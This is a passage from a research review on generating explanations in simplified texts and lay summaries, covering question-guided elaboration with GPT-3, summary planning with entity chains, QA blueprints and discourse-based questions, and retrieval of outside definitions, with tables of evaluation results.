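Wu and colleagues first trained the other models on about 19,000 questions from *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2020). People wrote these questions while reading the openings of news articles one sentence at a time, before seeing what came next. Wu and colleagues then continued training the models on ElabQUD. The target-given model received the target that ElabQUD's workers had marked. The target-predicting model had to find the target itself, and its predictor got the exact words right 48% of the time. This model still received the anchor sentence,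 which the workers had identified with the elaboration in front of them.

Two evaluators judged 50 questions from each source. They decided whether each question was reasonable to ask at that point and whether the editor's elaboration answered it.

| Questions from | Saw the elaboration | Reasonable | Answered by the elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Answer-shown model | Yes | 78% | 67% |
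| Target-given model | No | 42% | 18% |
| Target-predicting model | No | 42% | 12% |

The editor's elaboration answered 67% of the questions from the model that had seen it, but only 18% and 12% of those from the two models that had not. The drop from 67% is too large to be chance, although the difference between 18% and 12% could easily be chance with so few questions.

A low score in the last column does not always mean the model failed, since a passage can raise several good questions. One article is about whether children should play tackle football, which it calls a rough game. The editor added that players "get bounced around", which answers "Why is football a rough game?" The target-given model generated "What happens to players who get hurt playing football?" Wu and colleagues consider this a valid question that the editor did not answer.

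But this explains only some of the mismatches. The evaluators judged 58% of the questions from each of these two models unreasonable, even without comparing them with the editor's choice. Wu and colleagues say the models often generate good questions, which is a more favorable description than these ratings support.

Training on ElabQUD raised the similarity of the target-given model's questions to the human ones from 0.414 to 0.453 on the rescaled BERTScore. The answer-shown model scored 0.494 without any training on ElabQUD, so by this measure the new data closed about half of the gap. Judging from the evaluators' answers, the remaining gap was much wider than the scores suggest. Two questions about football can be very similar in wording and topic and still call for different answers.

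### Generating explanations with GPT-3

For step 2, Wu and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) without training it further. Each prompt contained up to five of the simplified sentences before the elaboration, followed by a question. For comparison, they also gave the model those sentences alone, and those sentences with the instruction "Please explain the last sentence in simple terms".

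Two linguistics students then compared seven texts for each of 50 passages: the editor's elaboration and six GPT-3 outputs. Without seeing the questions, they ranked the two texts that most resembled an explanation and, separately, the two that continued the passage most coherently. The table's "top two" figure combines first and second places. If the students had chosen at random, each source would have come first 14% of the time and in the top two 29% of the time.

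| GPT-3 received | BERTScore (rescaled) | BLEU | Like an explanation: first | Top two | Coherent: first | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 0.322 | 0.200 | 8% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| A human worker's question | 0.381 | 0.244 | 19% | 38% | 21% | 35% |
| The answer-shown model's question | 0.374 | 0.248 | 16% | 32% | 22% | 43% |
| The target-given model's question | 0.288 | 0.178 | 19% | 26% | 9% | 16% |
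| The target-predicting model's question | 0.282 | 0.172 | 10% | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| (Editor's own elaboration) | – | – | 27% | 58% | 28% | 59% |

The general instruction to explain the last sentence did worse than no instruction, with a BERTScore of 0.270. The students ranked its output first for coherence only 2% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that questions substantially improve the quality of generated elaborations. The table supports this for questions from the human workers and the answer-shown model, both of which could see the editor's elaboration when writing them. The workers were told not to reveal its content, but their choice of question still indicated what the elaboration was about, so GPT-3 only had to fill in the answer. For example, someone who has read that there are no nets under a tightrope walker will ask what happens if he falls, not how he learned to balance.

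Questions from the more realistic models led to lower automatic scores than the context alone did. BERTScore and BLEU both compare the output with the editor's sentence, so a good explanation of something else scores poorly. The students, who were not bound by that comparison, judged the output from the target-given model's questions to be the most explanation-like 19% of the time, as often as with human questions and far more often than with the context alone.

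This advantage almost disappears when second places count too. With the target-given model's questions, GPT-3 ranked in the top two for 26% of judgements, compared with 24% when it had the context alone. On coherence it did worse with the questions, at 16% compared with 24%. The target-predicting model's questions led to worse results than the context alone on both criteria. The experiment therefore shows that a good question helps GPT-3 write an explanation, but it doesn't show that the models of 2023 could generate good questions.

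It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from having a question. A question such as "What happened during the social revolution of the 1960s?" names the phrase to explain and indicates what to say about it. Wu and colleagues did not try a prompt that only named the phrase. The general instruction was a weak comparison because it referred to the whole sentence, so a paraphrase of that sentence was a fair response.

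The question about the 1960s comes from an article on the writer Alice Munro, whose stories drew on life in a small Canadian town. The editor explained that people in that period began to break free of traditional roles. The outputs from GPT-3 went wrong in several ways:

- With the context alone, it produced a quotation in which Munro declined to discuss the state of the novel. The quotation was fluent but off the subject, and GPT-3 had no source for it.
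- With the general instruction, it restated the last sentence.
- With the human question, it described a time of "great change and upheaval", which is true but tells a child little more than the word "revolution" does.
- With the target-given model's question about what came afterwards, it mostly repeated that Munro wrote about the town.
- With the target-predicting model's question, "Who caused the changes in the community?", it answered that this was not clear.

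The last answer at least avoids making something up, but it would puzzle a child, who never sees the question.

Nobody checked whether GPT-3's explanations were true. The students judged coherence and resemblance to an explanation, and a false sentence can do well on both. Like Srikanth and Li's best GPT-2 model, GPT-3 worked without the original article. A question might even encourage invention, because a model asked why something happened will usually give a reason, even without a basis for one.

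Good questions also seem to help models newer than GPT-3. In *A Meta-evaluation of Automatic Metrics for Elaborative Simplification*, Alshatti, Schockaert and Alva-Manchego (2026) gave ElabQUD's human-written questions to two newer small models and got more coherent output than with a descriptive prompt.

### Predicting which questions need an answer

The approach is weakest at finding the right question before anyone has written the answer. Most later research has tried to do this by generating many questions and rating their salience, or how much each one matters. Ko and colleagues had already collected such ratings in 2020, when workers scored from 1 to 5 whether the rest of the article should answer a question. The average was 3.18. But Ko and colleagues point out that background knowledge can be important to a reader even though articles typically leave it out. Editors often add this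 kind of information for children, so a rating based on what the article should contain would miss many of the questions that elaborations answer.

For *Which questions should I answer?* (2024), Wu and colleagues collected ratings of how much an answer to each question would help readers understand the text. For 311 of the questions, they also rated how fully the rest of the text answered them, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.65. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the ratings of helpfulness, predicted them with a correlation of 0.62. GPT-4's correlation was lower, at 0.23 with instructions alone and at most 0.42 with examples, because it rated too many questions as important.

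The researchers warn against using their model, which looks like the missing first step, when readers differ greatly from the writer's intended audience, such as people who read at a much lower level. They cite their own work on elaborative simplification. A child reading about natural selection or a patient reading a clinic note is such a reader. A salience model for simplification would need new ratings, preferably from the readers themselves.

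The link between salience and later answers also seems to depend on the kind of text. *Do we need to answer that question?* (Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz, 2026) repeated the test on 7,124 questions about 60 transcribed conversations and found a much weaker correlation. A writer can plan an article around what readers will wonder, but people in a conversation change the subject and already know things that aren't in the transcript.

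Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, tried to measure the value of an answer directly. A language model plays a student who has not read a textbook chapter and takes an exam on it, using only a set of questions and answers. The utility of one question-and-answer pair is

u = ½(score with this pair alone − score with no pairs) + ½(score with all pairs − score with all but this one)

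If a pair alone raises the score from 20 to 30, and removing it from the full set lowers the score from 60 to 58, its utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 points. The second term prevents a pair from getting full credit for information that other pairs also provide.

Utility had almost no relation to salience, with a correlation of 0.10. For example, a question about what the twelve principles of green chemistry are had low salience but high utility. When people took a shorter version of the test, their own ratings of the questions' usefulness had a correlation of 0.32 with utility and about zero with salience. A question that seems important therefore won't necessarily have a helpful answer. However, a language model supplied the salience ratings, and models were poor at rating salience in the 2024 study. "Useful" here also means useful for answering particular exam questions, which is not why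 most people read a news article or a clinic note.

Asking readers is a more direct way to find out when they want help. In *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (2024), adults read 900 definitions from 13 fields. Difficult concepts caused trouble in 52% of the definitions, but readers asked for help with those concepts in only 28%. A system that explained every difficult concept would probably explain more than these readers wanted. Most had education beyond high school, so children might well ask for more help.

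More recent models still have trouble generating questions that need an answer. Wu, Rudman and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal QUD*, tested whether models could ask questions about a figure in a scientific paper that only the paper's text would answer. Open models such as Qwen 3.5 mostly asked about things that the figure already showed. To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions after giving it the paragraphs that discuss each figure, which contained the answers. The papers' own authors then judged 708 of the 1,250 questions for relevance to the main argument. Training Qwen on the collection increased its rate of salient questions by 6% and its rate of questions that the figure alone could not answer by 8%.

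## Planning the explanations in a whole summary, 2021–2025

Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 write one explanation at a time, always where an editor had already added one. A lay summary, which presents a scientific paper to non-specialists, may need several explanations, and the system has to decide where they go. One approach is to have the model write a plan, or list of contents, before the summary. As with a single question, a person or program can check and change the plan, and the model can refer to all of it while writing each sentence. Researchers first used plans to keep unsupported content out of summaries, and only later to add explanations.

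### Plans made of names, dates and numbers

In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a summariser to begin with an entity chain, a list of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, in order of appearance. They extracted the chains from the reference summaries. For a summary about the film *Frozen*, the chain starts with "Frozen" and "Disney" and then lists the main characters.

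Planning alone did not make the summaries more faithful. If a journalist's summary names someone the article doesn't mention, its chain includes that name too, and the model learns to plan such additions. About 7,800 of the 11,300 test articles in XSum have summaries with this kind of mismatch. Raters graded summaries of 50 of these articles for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The ordinary model scored 3.15, a model fine-tuned to plan scored 3.11, and one also trained to plan during pretraining scored 3.31.

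The plans were more useful when a program deleted every entity that was missing from the article and the model then wrote a summary from the shortened chain. This raised the third model's score from 3.31 to 3.53, and the share of its entities that appeared in the article from 36% to 75%. The score reached 3.85 when the researchers also trained the model only on references whose entities all appeared in the article. Only this combination was significantly better than the ordinary model.

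The program's deletions can remove true additions as well as false ones. For a story about a footballer's transfer, the model's plan included "Liam Leahy" and a "two"-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two", and the model instead wrote that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", a phrase with no entity for the program to check. According to the journalist's summary, the player's name was Luke, but the contract was for two years.

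### Plans made of questions and answers

*Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) drew on the theory of questions under discussion and replaced the chain with a blueprint, an ordered list of questions with short answers. To build each blueprint, a program generated many question-answer pairs from the reference, discarded those for which a question-answering model gave a different answer, and kept at most one pair for each claim.

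The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that a classifier labeled as supported by the source. The three collections contain answers compiled from web pages (AQuaMuSe), introductions to Wikipedia articles (WikiCatSum) and summaries of television episodes (SummScreen).

| Method | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Whole blueprint, then the summary | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
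| Answers only, then the summary | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| Blueprint and summary one sentence at a time | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| The same, without questions the source cannot answer | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |
| Separate models for blueprint and summary | 61.4 | 49.7 | 1.2 |

Planning one sentence at a time helped most. The improvement was small on AQuaMuSe, where the references mostly copy the source, and larger on the other two datasets. People did not check the summaries against the sources. When they picked the best summary on AQuaMuSe, they chose the one written without a plan 49% of the time and the one planned sentence by sentence 30% of the time.

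A blueprint can also contain a mistake, which the model then repeats in the summary. One blueprint included a question about the year the novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, with the answer 2007. The summary included this claim, although the book came out in 2009 and never won the prize. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) describes a version that copies its questions from a set generated from the input. This should keep the plan closer to the source, but many explanations answer questions that the source doesn't address.

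### Finding the explanations in human summaries

Blueprint answers are mostly names and short phrases, so they are poorly suited to planning an analogy or a few sentences of background. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built plans specifically for explanations. They used SciNews, eLife and PLOS, three collections of scientific papers with lay summaries.

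To find the explanations, they used rhetorical structure theory, which Mann and Thompson introduced in 1987. The theory represents a text as a tree. The leaves are elementary discourse units, typically clauses, and relations such as contrast or cause join neighbouring units into larger ones until the tree covers the whole text. In many relations, one part (the nucleus) carries the main point and the other (the satellite) supports it. In one eLife summary, the nucleus is the statement that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, uses feedback from one movement to adjust the timing of the next. The satellite compares the cerebellum to a coach who watches a move and gives tips for the next one.

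Liu and colleagues chose four of the parser's 18 types of relation as explanatory. These examples are paraphrased from their appendix.

| Relation | Main point | Explanatory unit |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The government declared a state of emergency | A storm had caused massive flooding |
| Elaboration | Many animals hibernate | Bears sleep through the cold months in caves or dens |
| Explanation | She missed the meeting | Her car broke down |
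| Comparison | A computer's memory stores information | It works like a human brain |

As counted by a parsing program called DMRST, explanatory units make up 19.0% of the lay summaries in eLife and 18.2% in PLOS. That is about three times their share of the summaries written for experts, which is 6.3% in eLife and 5.1% in PLOS. They make up about 5% of the papers themselves.

These percentages are much higher than the 2% to 4% of Newsela sentences that editors had added as explanations, but they measure something different. The parser processes only the summary, so it also counts explanations that the writer took from the paper. The categories are also broad. They include reasons for events, such as a broken-down car that explains an absence, which are a different kind of explanation from the definition of a technical term.

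### From explanations to questions

Next, GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote a question for each explanation. Liu and colleagues say they gave it the sentence the writer had explained and the sentences before it. The questions, without answers and in the same order as the explanations, form a plan. In the cerebellum example, one trained model's plan included the question of what the cerebellum's role could be compared to, and the model's summary began by comparing the cerebellum to a coach.

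Liu and colleagues used the plans to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways:

- Plan-Output is a single model that reads the paper, writes the questions and continues with the summary.
- Plan-Input consists of two models. The first writes the questions, and the second receives them together with the paper and writes the summary.

Plan-Input's second model trains on questions derived from human summaries, but in use it gets the first model's questions, which may be worse. This mismatch resembles exposure bias, and separate models had previously done badly with blueprints. Plan-Input still did slightly better than Plan-Output on most measures. One likely reason is that a model can copy a wrong answer from a blueprint into the summary, whereas Plan-Input's second model gets only questions and has to look for the answers in the paper. The two systems also used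 different underlying models, so the planning method may not account for all of the difference.

### More explanations, and more accurate summaries

The table compares the two planning models with human writers, Mistral fine-tuned without a plan, and a blueprint model that Liu and colleagues rebuilt on Mistral. For VeriScore, GPT-4o extracts the claims in a summary and checks them against outside sources. SummaC uses a classifier to estimate how well the paper supports each sentence of the summary. The last column gives SummaC scores after a second check against Wikipedia.

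| Collection | Summaries from | Explanatory units (%) | VeriScore | SummaC, paper only | SummaC with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciNews | No plan | 13.6 | 0.56 | 64.10 | 69.73 |
| SciNews | Blueprint | 15.0 | 0.62 | 72.35 | 75.18 |
| SciNews | Plan-Output | 17.5 | 0.67 | 72.29 | 75.03 |
| SciNews | Plan-Input | 17.7 | 0.71 | 72.40 | 75.38 |
| SciNews | Humans | 18.9 | 0.81 | 45.08 | 81.94 |
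| eLife | No plan | 13.6 | 0.58 | 58.31 | 62.33 |
| eLife | Blueprint | 14.5 | 0.62 | 60.31 | 65.44 |
| eLife | Plan-Output | 17.7 | 0.70 | 61.33 | 68.21 |
| eLife | Plan-Input | 17.7 | 0.75 | 61.35 | 68.28 |
| eLife | Humans | 19.0 | 0.83 | 49.38 | 82.28 |
| PLOS | No plan | 13.7 | 0.57 | 60.02 | 75.25 |
| PLOS | Blueprint | 14.7 | 0.63 | 62.22 | 77.67 |
| PLOS | Plan-Output | 18.1 | 0.74 | 62.25 | 77.79 |
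| PLOS | Plan-Input | 17.7 | 0.72 | 62.27 | 77.95 |
| PLOS | Humans | 18.2 | 0.87 | 53.43 | 84.71 |

The model without a plan explained less than human writers. This is some of the most direct evidence that models trained end to end leave out explanations. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, explained even less, at 11% to 12%. Plan-Input came close to the human share on all three collections.

Decoding may be part of the reason. An explanation is seldom the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding can leave explanations out altogether. But if every plan in the training data contains, say, three questions, the model will write three questions and then try to answer them. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they used beam search, which also favours probable continuations.

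Plan-Input closed between half and two-thirds of the VeriScore gap between the model without a plan and human writers. A true claim about a new experiment may be hard to find elsewhere, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that 29% of the claims were false. Even the human summaries scored only 0.81 to 0.87.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with blueprints is less fair than it looks. They rebuilt the version that plans only answers before it writes, which they call the best-performing one. That version had good ROUGE scores, but the version that plans one sentence at a time was more faithful on every collection. On WikiCatSum, the version they rebuilt was less faithful than a model without a plan.

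Plan-Input raised ROUGE-L from 46.1 without a plan to 46.4 on SciNews, from 47.7 to 48.6 on eLife, and from 40.2 to 41.6 on PLOS. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore rose by less than 1.5 points, while D-SARI, a version of SARI for whole documents, rose by about seven. By the Flesch formula, the planned summaries were easier to read than the unplanned ones and slightly easier than the human-written ones. They were also up to 8% longer than the unplanned ones.

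### What happened when the check included Wikipedia

When SummaC compared summaries only with the papers, the human-written ones scored lowest in the table on every collection. On SciNews they scored 45.08, about the same as Mistral without fine-tuning (46.11). A developer relying on this score would conclude that a professional's summary was about as unfaithful as one from a model that had not been fine-tuned.

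Liu and colleagues therefore rechecked every sentence that scored below 0.5 against relevant Wikipedia articles and kept the highest score. The human score on SciNews rose to 81.94, above Plan-Input's 75.38, while untrained Mistral reached 52.65. The human writers had added a great deal that was not in the papers, but Wikipedia supported much of it.

The recheck recovered about two-thirds of the points that human summaries had lost on each collection. For Plan-Input's summaries, it recovered 11% of the lost points on SciNews, 18% on eLife and 42% on PLOS. Plan-Input's statements that the paper did not support were therefore less likely than those in human summaries to have support elsewhere. The recheck can only raise a score, which favours summaries with many low-scoring sentences. This cannot explain the whole difference, because untrained Mistral had as many points to gain.

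Plan-Input probably takes most of its extra explanations from the paper being summarized. Support from the paper rose from 64.10 to 72.40 on SciNews and by two or three points on the other collections. It should have fallen if the explanations brought in outside knowledge, as human explanations often do. Relying on the paper is safer but leaves out some of what human writers add.

This version of SummaC does not measure whether a true addition is useful. It could also give a high score to a sentence that misreports the experiment but agrees with a Wikipedia article. The report later describes other ways of checking additions and the errors these methods make.

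### Testing whether the questions matter

Any plan might help simply by giving the model an outline. To test this, Liu and colleagues built plans from other parts of the human summaries and retrained Plan-Input with them. The table shows the VeriScore results.

| Questions based on | SciNews | eLife | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Explanatory units | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
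| Non-explanatory units | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| All units | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Random units, as many as there are explanations | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| First units, as many as there are explanations | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Plans built from non-explanatory units were worse than no plan. This may be partly because the plans were long. A typical SciNews summary has about eight explanatory units and more than thirty others, and a long list of questions is hard to predict. Plans based on all the units also did badly, even though they included the explanations. Random units give plans of the right length, but a model cannot learn to predict a random choice. Plans based on the first few units avoid both problems, and they did about as well as no plan. This is good evidence that plans help when they contain questions about the explanations.

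Liu and colleagues also deleted questions from finished plans. Removing the questions that led to comparisons cut the share of comparisons in Plan-Input's SciNews summaries from 2.6% to 0.3%. The shares of the other three types of explanation fell by 73% to 81% when their questions were removed. The questions therefore control what the model explains. A developer could delete questions to leave out analogies for readers who don't need them, but the experiment did not test whether adding a question produces a good explanation.

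The method worked about as well with a parser based on the LLaMA language model as with DMRST. Questions from two open models gave smaller gains than GPT-4o's questions, but the summaries still scored higher than those from the best earlier systems. Replacing all the questions with irrelevant ones made the summaries much worse.

### Fifteen summaries and one judge

Human raters assessed summaries of only 15 papers, five from each collection. Three students of computer science or computational linguistics rated each of five summaries per paper, giving 225 assessments. They could consult books, papers and Wikipedia, but not AI tools.

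The raters preferred the human summaries, especially for the accuracy and usefulness of their explanations. Among the models, Plan-Input had the highest average on every measure. Its lead over all the other models was statistically significant for the usefulness of explanations and for accessibility, but Liu and colleagues do not report a significant lead for accuracy. With 15 papers, a real difference in accuracy could easily go undetected. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence that planning makes explanations more useful than that it makes them more accurate.

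Specialists judged the six explanations that the students could not. One explanation from the blueprint model scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy but 2 for usefulness, which shows that an accurate addition can be unhelpful.

In this study, GPT-4o wrote the questions for the training plans, checked the claims for VeriScore and rated the summaries of the full test sets, so its judgements might be biased towards models trained on its questions. This is less of a concern because GPT-4o gave its own summaries the lowest ratings, and because the plans based on other units, whose questions it also wrote, did not raise VeriScore in the same way. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with the students', but it rated Plan-Input significantly more faithful than the other models only on SciNews.

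The published examples include serious mistakes. One is in a summary of a paper about Musashi-1, a protein that promotes cell growth and can contribute to cancer. According to the human summary, mice without the protein die shortly after birth, and reducing it slows the growth of colon tumours. In Plan-Input's summary, the mice survive into adulthood and reducing the protein makes the tumours grow faster. The plan included a sensible question about what reducing the protein does to tumours and what this suggests for treatment. After reversing the effect on tumours, the summary added that the protein might both promote and suppress them, an explanation that fits only the false result.

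Liu and colleagues present this case as an example of planning avoiding other models' errors, such as the claim that oleic acid permanently destroys the protein. Yet the summary written without a plan did not reverse the main findings. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can answer a good question incorrectly even when the paper contains the correct answer.

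### Planning with newer models

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, analyses the source instead of the human summaries. A language model parses passages from the source into trees, identifies how the passages relate to one another and writes a plan based on both. Using Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, without fine-tuning, the method scored 69.5 on SummaC for SciNews, compared with 60.4 when the same model received the passages without this analysis. Fine-tuning the model to use the analysis raised the score to 74.0, slightly above Plan-Input's 72.4.

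These scores come from the version of SummaC that checks summaries against the source alone. Human writers scored 45.1 on it, so a higher score may mean that the model adds fewer outside explanations, including good ones. Three students again rated summaries of 15 papers, now on a scale of 1 to 3, and gave *Disco-RAG* an average of 2.53 for faithfulness and the human summaries 2.88. In a separate test with questions about long documents, removing the plan lowered the score from 62.1 to 59.8, and removing the trees lowered it to 56.2. Most of the benefit there seems to come from analyzing the source rather than from the plan.

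Simply telling a capable model to plan may not help. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared several ways of prompting GPT-4.1 on eight collections. In one, the model first outlined the summary's goal, style and main information. In another, it wrote and answered questions about the document. Both methods produced summaries that closely resembled the references but scored lower on faithfulness than those from a plain request for a summary. GPT-5, which reasons internally before it answers, was the most faithful. These were ordinary summaries, and the models were not told to plan explanations, so the result does not contradict the evidence for Plan-Input.

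Yuan and Zhang also give a reason to be cautious about automatic judges. A GPT-based judge rated the faithfulness of five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while people rated it between 3.98 and 4.42.

Other recent systems use plans to stay close to the source. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025), a model summarises a long text using selected sentences, such as 30 from a meeting transcript. *ReSUM* (2026) divides the work among several agents. One chooses the subtopics and instructs the others, including a writer that must rely strictly on passages retrieved from the transcript. That rule is meant to keep out invented content, but it also excludes any explanation that nobody gave at the meeting.

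## Retrieving the facts an explanation needs, 2022–2026

A plan may call for an explanation of what a virus is, but it doesn't supply the facts. If the source doesn't contain them either, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Retrieval augmentation is an alternative in which a program searches an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a medical dictionary, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Systems built before neural networks came into use looked up definitions in a similar way, but a language model can also rewrite the entry to fit the text.

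### From a difficult term to an explanation

Gupta and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Shared Task at Biolaysumm2025*, describe LayForge, a system with clearly separate steps. A large language model first drafts a lay summary of a research paper. The system then improves the draft:

1. A second model picks out biomedical terms that a layperson may not know.
2. The program uses each term as a query.
3. It fetches a definition from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US database that combines many medical vocabularies.
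4. It gives the definitions to the language model along with the draft. (Many other systems pass them along with the source.)
5. The language model rewrites the draft, either explaining the terms or replacing them.

In the published example, about a rare genetic disorder, the search worked but the program twice looked up the wrong term. One fetched definition describes a molecule as "a compound involved in the first step of N-glycosylation". The final summary calls it "a crucial molecule, essential for a process called N-glycosylation", but doesn't explain that this process attaches sugars to proteins. Another definition says that muscle weakness is a reduction in the strength of muscles, which most readers already know.

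People also find it hard to agree on which terms to explain. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on 400 medical abstracts, with an average of 26 difficult terms each. The annotators' choices of terms matched with an F1 score of only 0.52, although many disagreements were about where a term begins or ends. They also had to decide how to treat each term. "Myocardial infarction" can become "heart attack", but "duodenum" has no common equivalent and needs an explanation. Other options were to use a broader term, give an example or leave the term out. Agreement on these choices was 0.46, partly because several can be right for the same term.

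The competing systems struggled with both decisions. Once they had a term and a treatment, however, the ones based on large language models wrote replacements that experts judged accurate and simple, though not brief. Choosing what to explain therefore seems harder for these models than writing the explanation. Defining all 26 terms would overwhelm an abstract. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* notes that not all jargon in clinic notes is equally important.

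### Early experiments on the CELLS corpus

In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) collected 62,886 scientific abstracts with expert-written lay summaries from 12 journals and called the collection CELLS. To study explanations, they used a program to match similar sentences in each abstract and summary, and treated the unmatched summary sentences as likely additions. This produced 47,157 shorter pairs.

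Two annotators checked 250 of these pairs and found outside information in 63%. Of those, 76% contained motivation, such as a disease's history or how common it is, 38% contained a definition and 11% an example, with some containing more than one kind. Definitions are a minority, as in Newsela, but retrieval can supply more than a dictionary can because an encyclopedia also covers much of the motivation, such as when Zika broke out in Brazil.

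The researchers fine-tuned BART with three kinds of retrieved material:

- UMLS definitions of the medical terms in the source
- Wikipedia definitions of the three keywords that best represented the source
- Wikipedia passages related to the source as a whole, from a collection of 21 million passages of 100 words each

The third method has no step that names a term to explain. One network turns the source *s* into a vector, q(s), and another turns each passage *z* into a vector, d(z). The program fetches the five passages with the highest products d(z)·q(s). A passage's weight, p(z | s), is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(s)), and the probability of an output *t* is approximately

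p(t | s) ≈ Σ_z p(z | s) p(t | s, z)

Suppose a search for the mummy article finds a passage on blood vessels, with a weight of 0.6, and one on arterial roads, with a weight of 0.4. If the model would write the correct definition of "artery" with probability 0.5 given the first passage and 0.05 given the second, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The irrelevant passage lowers the probability of a correct definition from 0.5 to 0.32, even though the relevant passage ranks first.

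Both Wikipedia methods brought BART's explanations closer to the human ones on BERTScore, with little or no gain on ROUGE-L. Twelve people without biomedical training rated some of the outputs. They found the keyword method's text understandable but its additions the least relevant. Searching with the whole source produced more relevant additions, but the text was harder to follow. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts have difficulty judging whether such additions are true.

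The published examples include serious errors. The keyword method produced the false claim that mosquitoes transmit Marburg virus, and the whole-source method produced the false claim that it causes Ebola virus disease. People catch Marburg, a relative of the Ebola virus, from fruit bats or from one another. The examples don't include the fetched passages or any output from BART without retrieval, so we can't tell whether the search or the model caused these errors. In another example, the human writer mentioned coral diseases that become more common in summer as an illustration, but none of the models gave one.

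Giving Wikipedia definitions to GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were not fine-tuned, made their output less like the human summaries. However, the output scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula and used more familiar words.

### Adding a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph represents facts as links between concepts. In *Enhancing Biomedical Lay Summarisation with External Knowledge Graphs*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built one for each of 4,828 eLife papers. Each graph linked the paper's sections to the UMLS concepts they mention, linked those concepts to broader types, and included definitions. The definitions had an average US school grade level of 10.6, compared with 10.9 for eLife's lay summaries and 15.6 for its abstracts.

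They tested three ways of adding this material to Longformer, an encoder-decoder model for long documents. The simplest method added definitions of the main concepts as ordinary text before the paper. The other two used a neural network to turn the graph into vectors. In one, the model combined these vectors with the encoder's output, and in the other, the decoder used them as a separate input while generating text.

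Two researchers in language technology judged every sentence in summaries of five papers. BARTScore is an automatic measure of factual consistency, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Method | Readable sentences (%) | Factually correct sentences (%) | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 78.1 | 61.0 | −2.56 |
| Definitions added as text | 96.9 | 68.5 | −2.45 |
| Graph combined with encoder output | 97.0 | 56.0 | −2.35 |
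| Graph consulted by decoder | 95.7 | 63.8 | −2.48 |

Two experts, estimating what a layperson would understand, judged that all three methods made the summaries significantly more readable. None of the differences in factual correctness was significant, and even with definitions added as text, nearly a third of the sentences failed on correctness. The method with the best BARTScore was the one the judges found least accurate, so the automatic results are poor evidence that the graphs made the summaries more accurate.

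### With and without retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Two recent sources compare lay summaries written with and without outside knowledge. In *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report on a competition to summarise biomedical papers. Four teams, including LayForge's developers (Aard), entered both the part that allowed only the paper and the part that required outside knowledge. In *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) tested two small models on 5,000 radiology reports, with and without definitions taken mostly from Wikipedia.

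In the table, a lower grade level means easier text. The other measures estimate how well the source supports the summary. The last two columns give AlignScore for the four teams and, for the radiology models, FENICE, which checks individual claims.

| System | Grade level, without | Grade level, with | SummaC, without | SummaC, with | AlignScore or FENICE, without | AlignScore or FENICE, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
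| Aard (LayForge) | 14.6 | 11.2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CUTN_Bio | 10.5 | 13.4 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 5cNLP | 16.1 | 16.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| LTRC | 13.4 | 13.7 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 6.6 | 7.1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 10.6 | 9.8 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| BioBART, fine-tuned | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

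Outside knowledge made the text easier to read in only three of the seven comparisons. The four teams' results are weak evidence about retrieval itself, because some test papers differed between the two parts and teams could change more than retrieval. LayForge, for example, also rewrote its draft an extra time.

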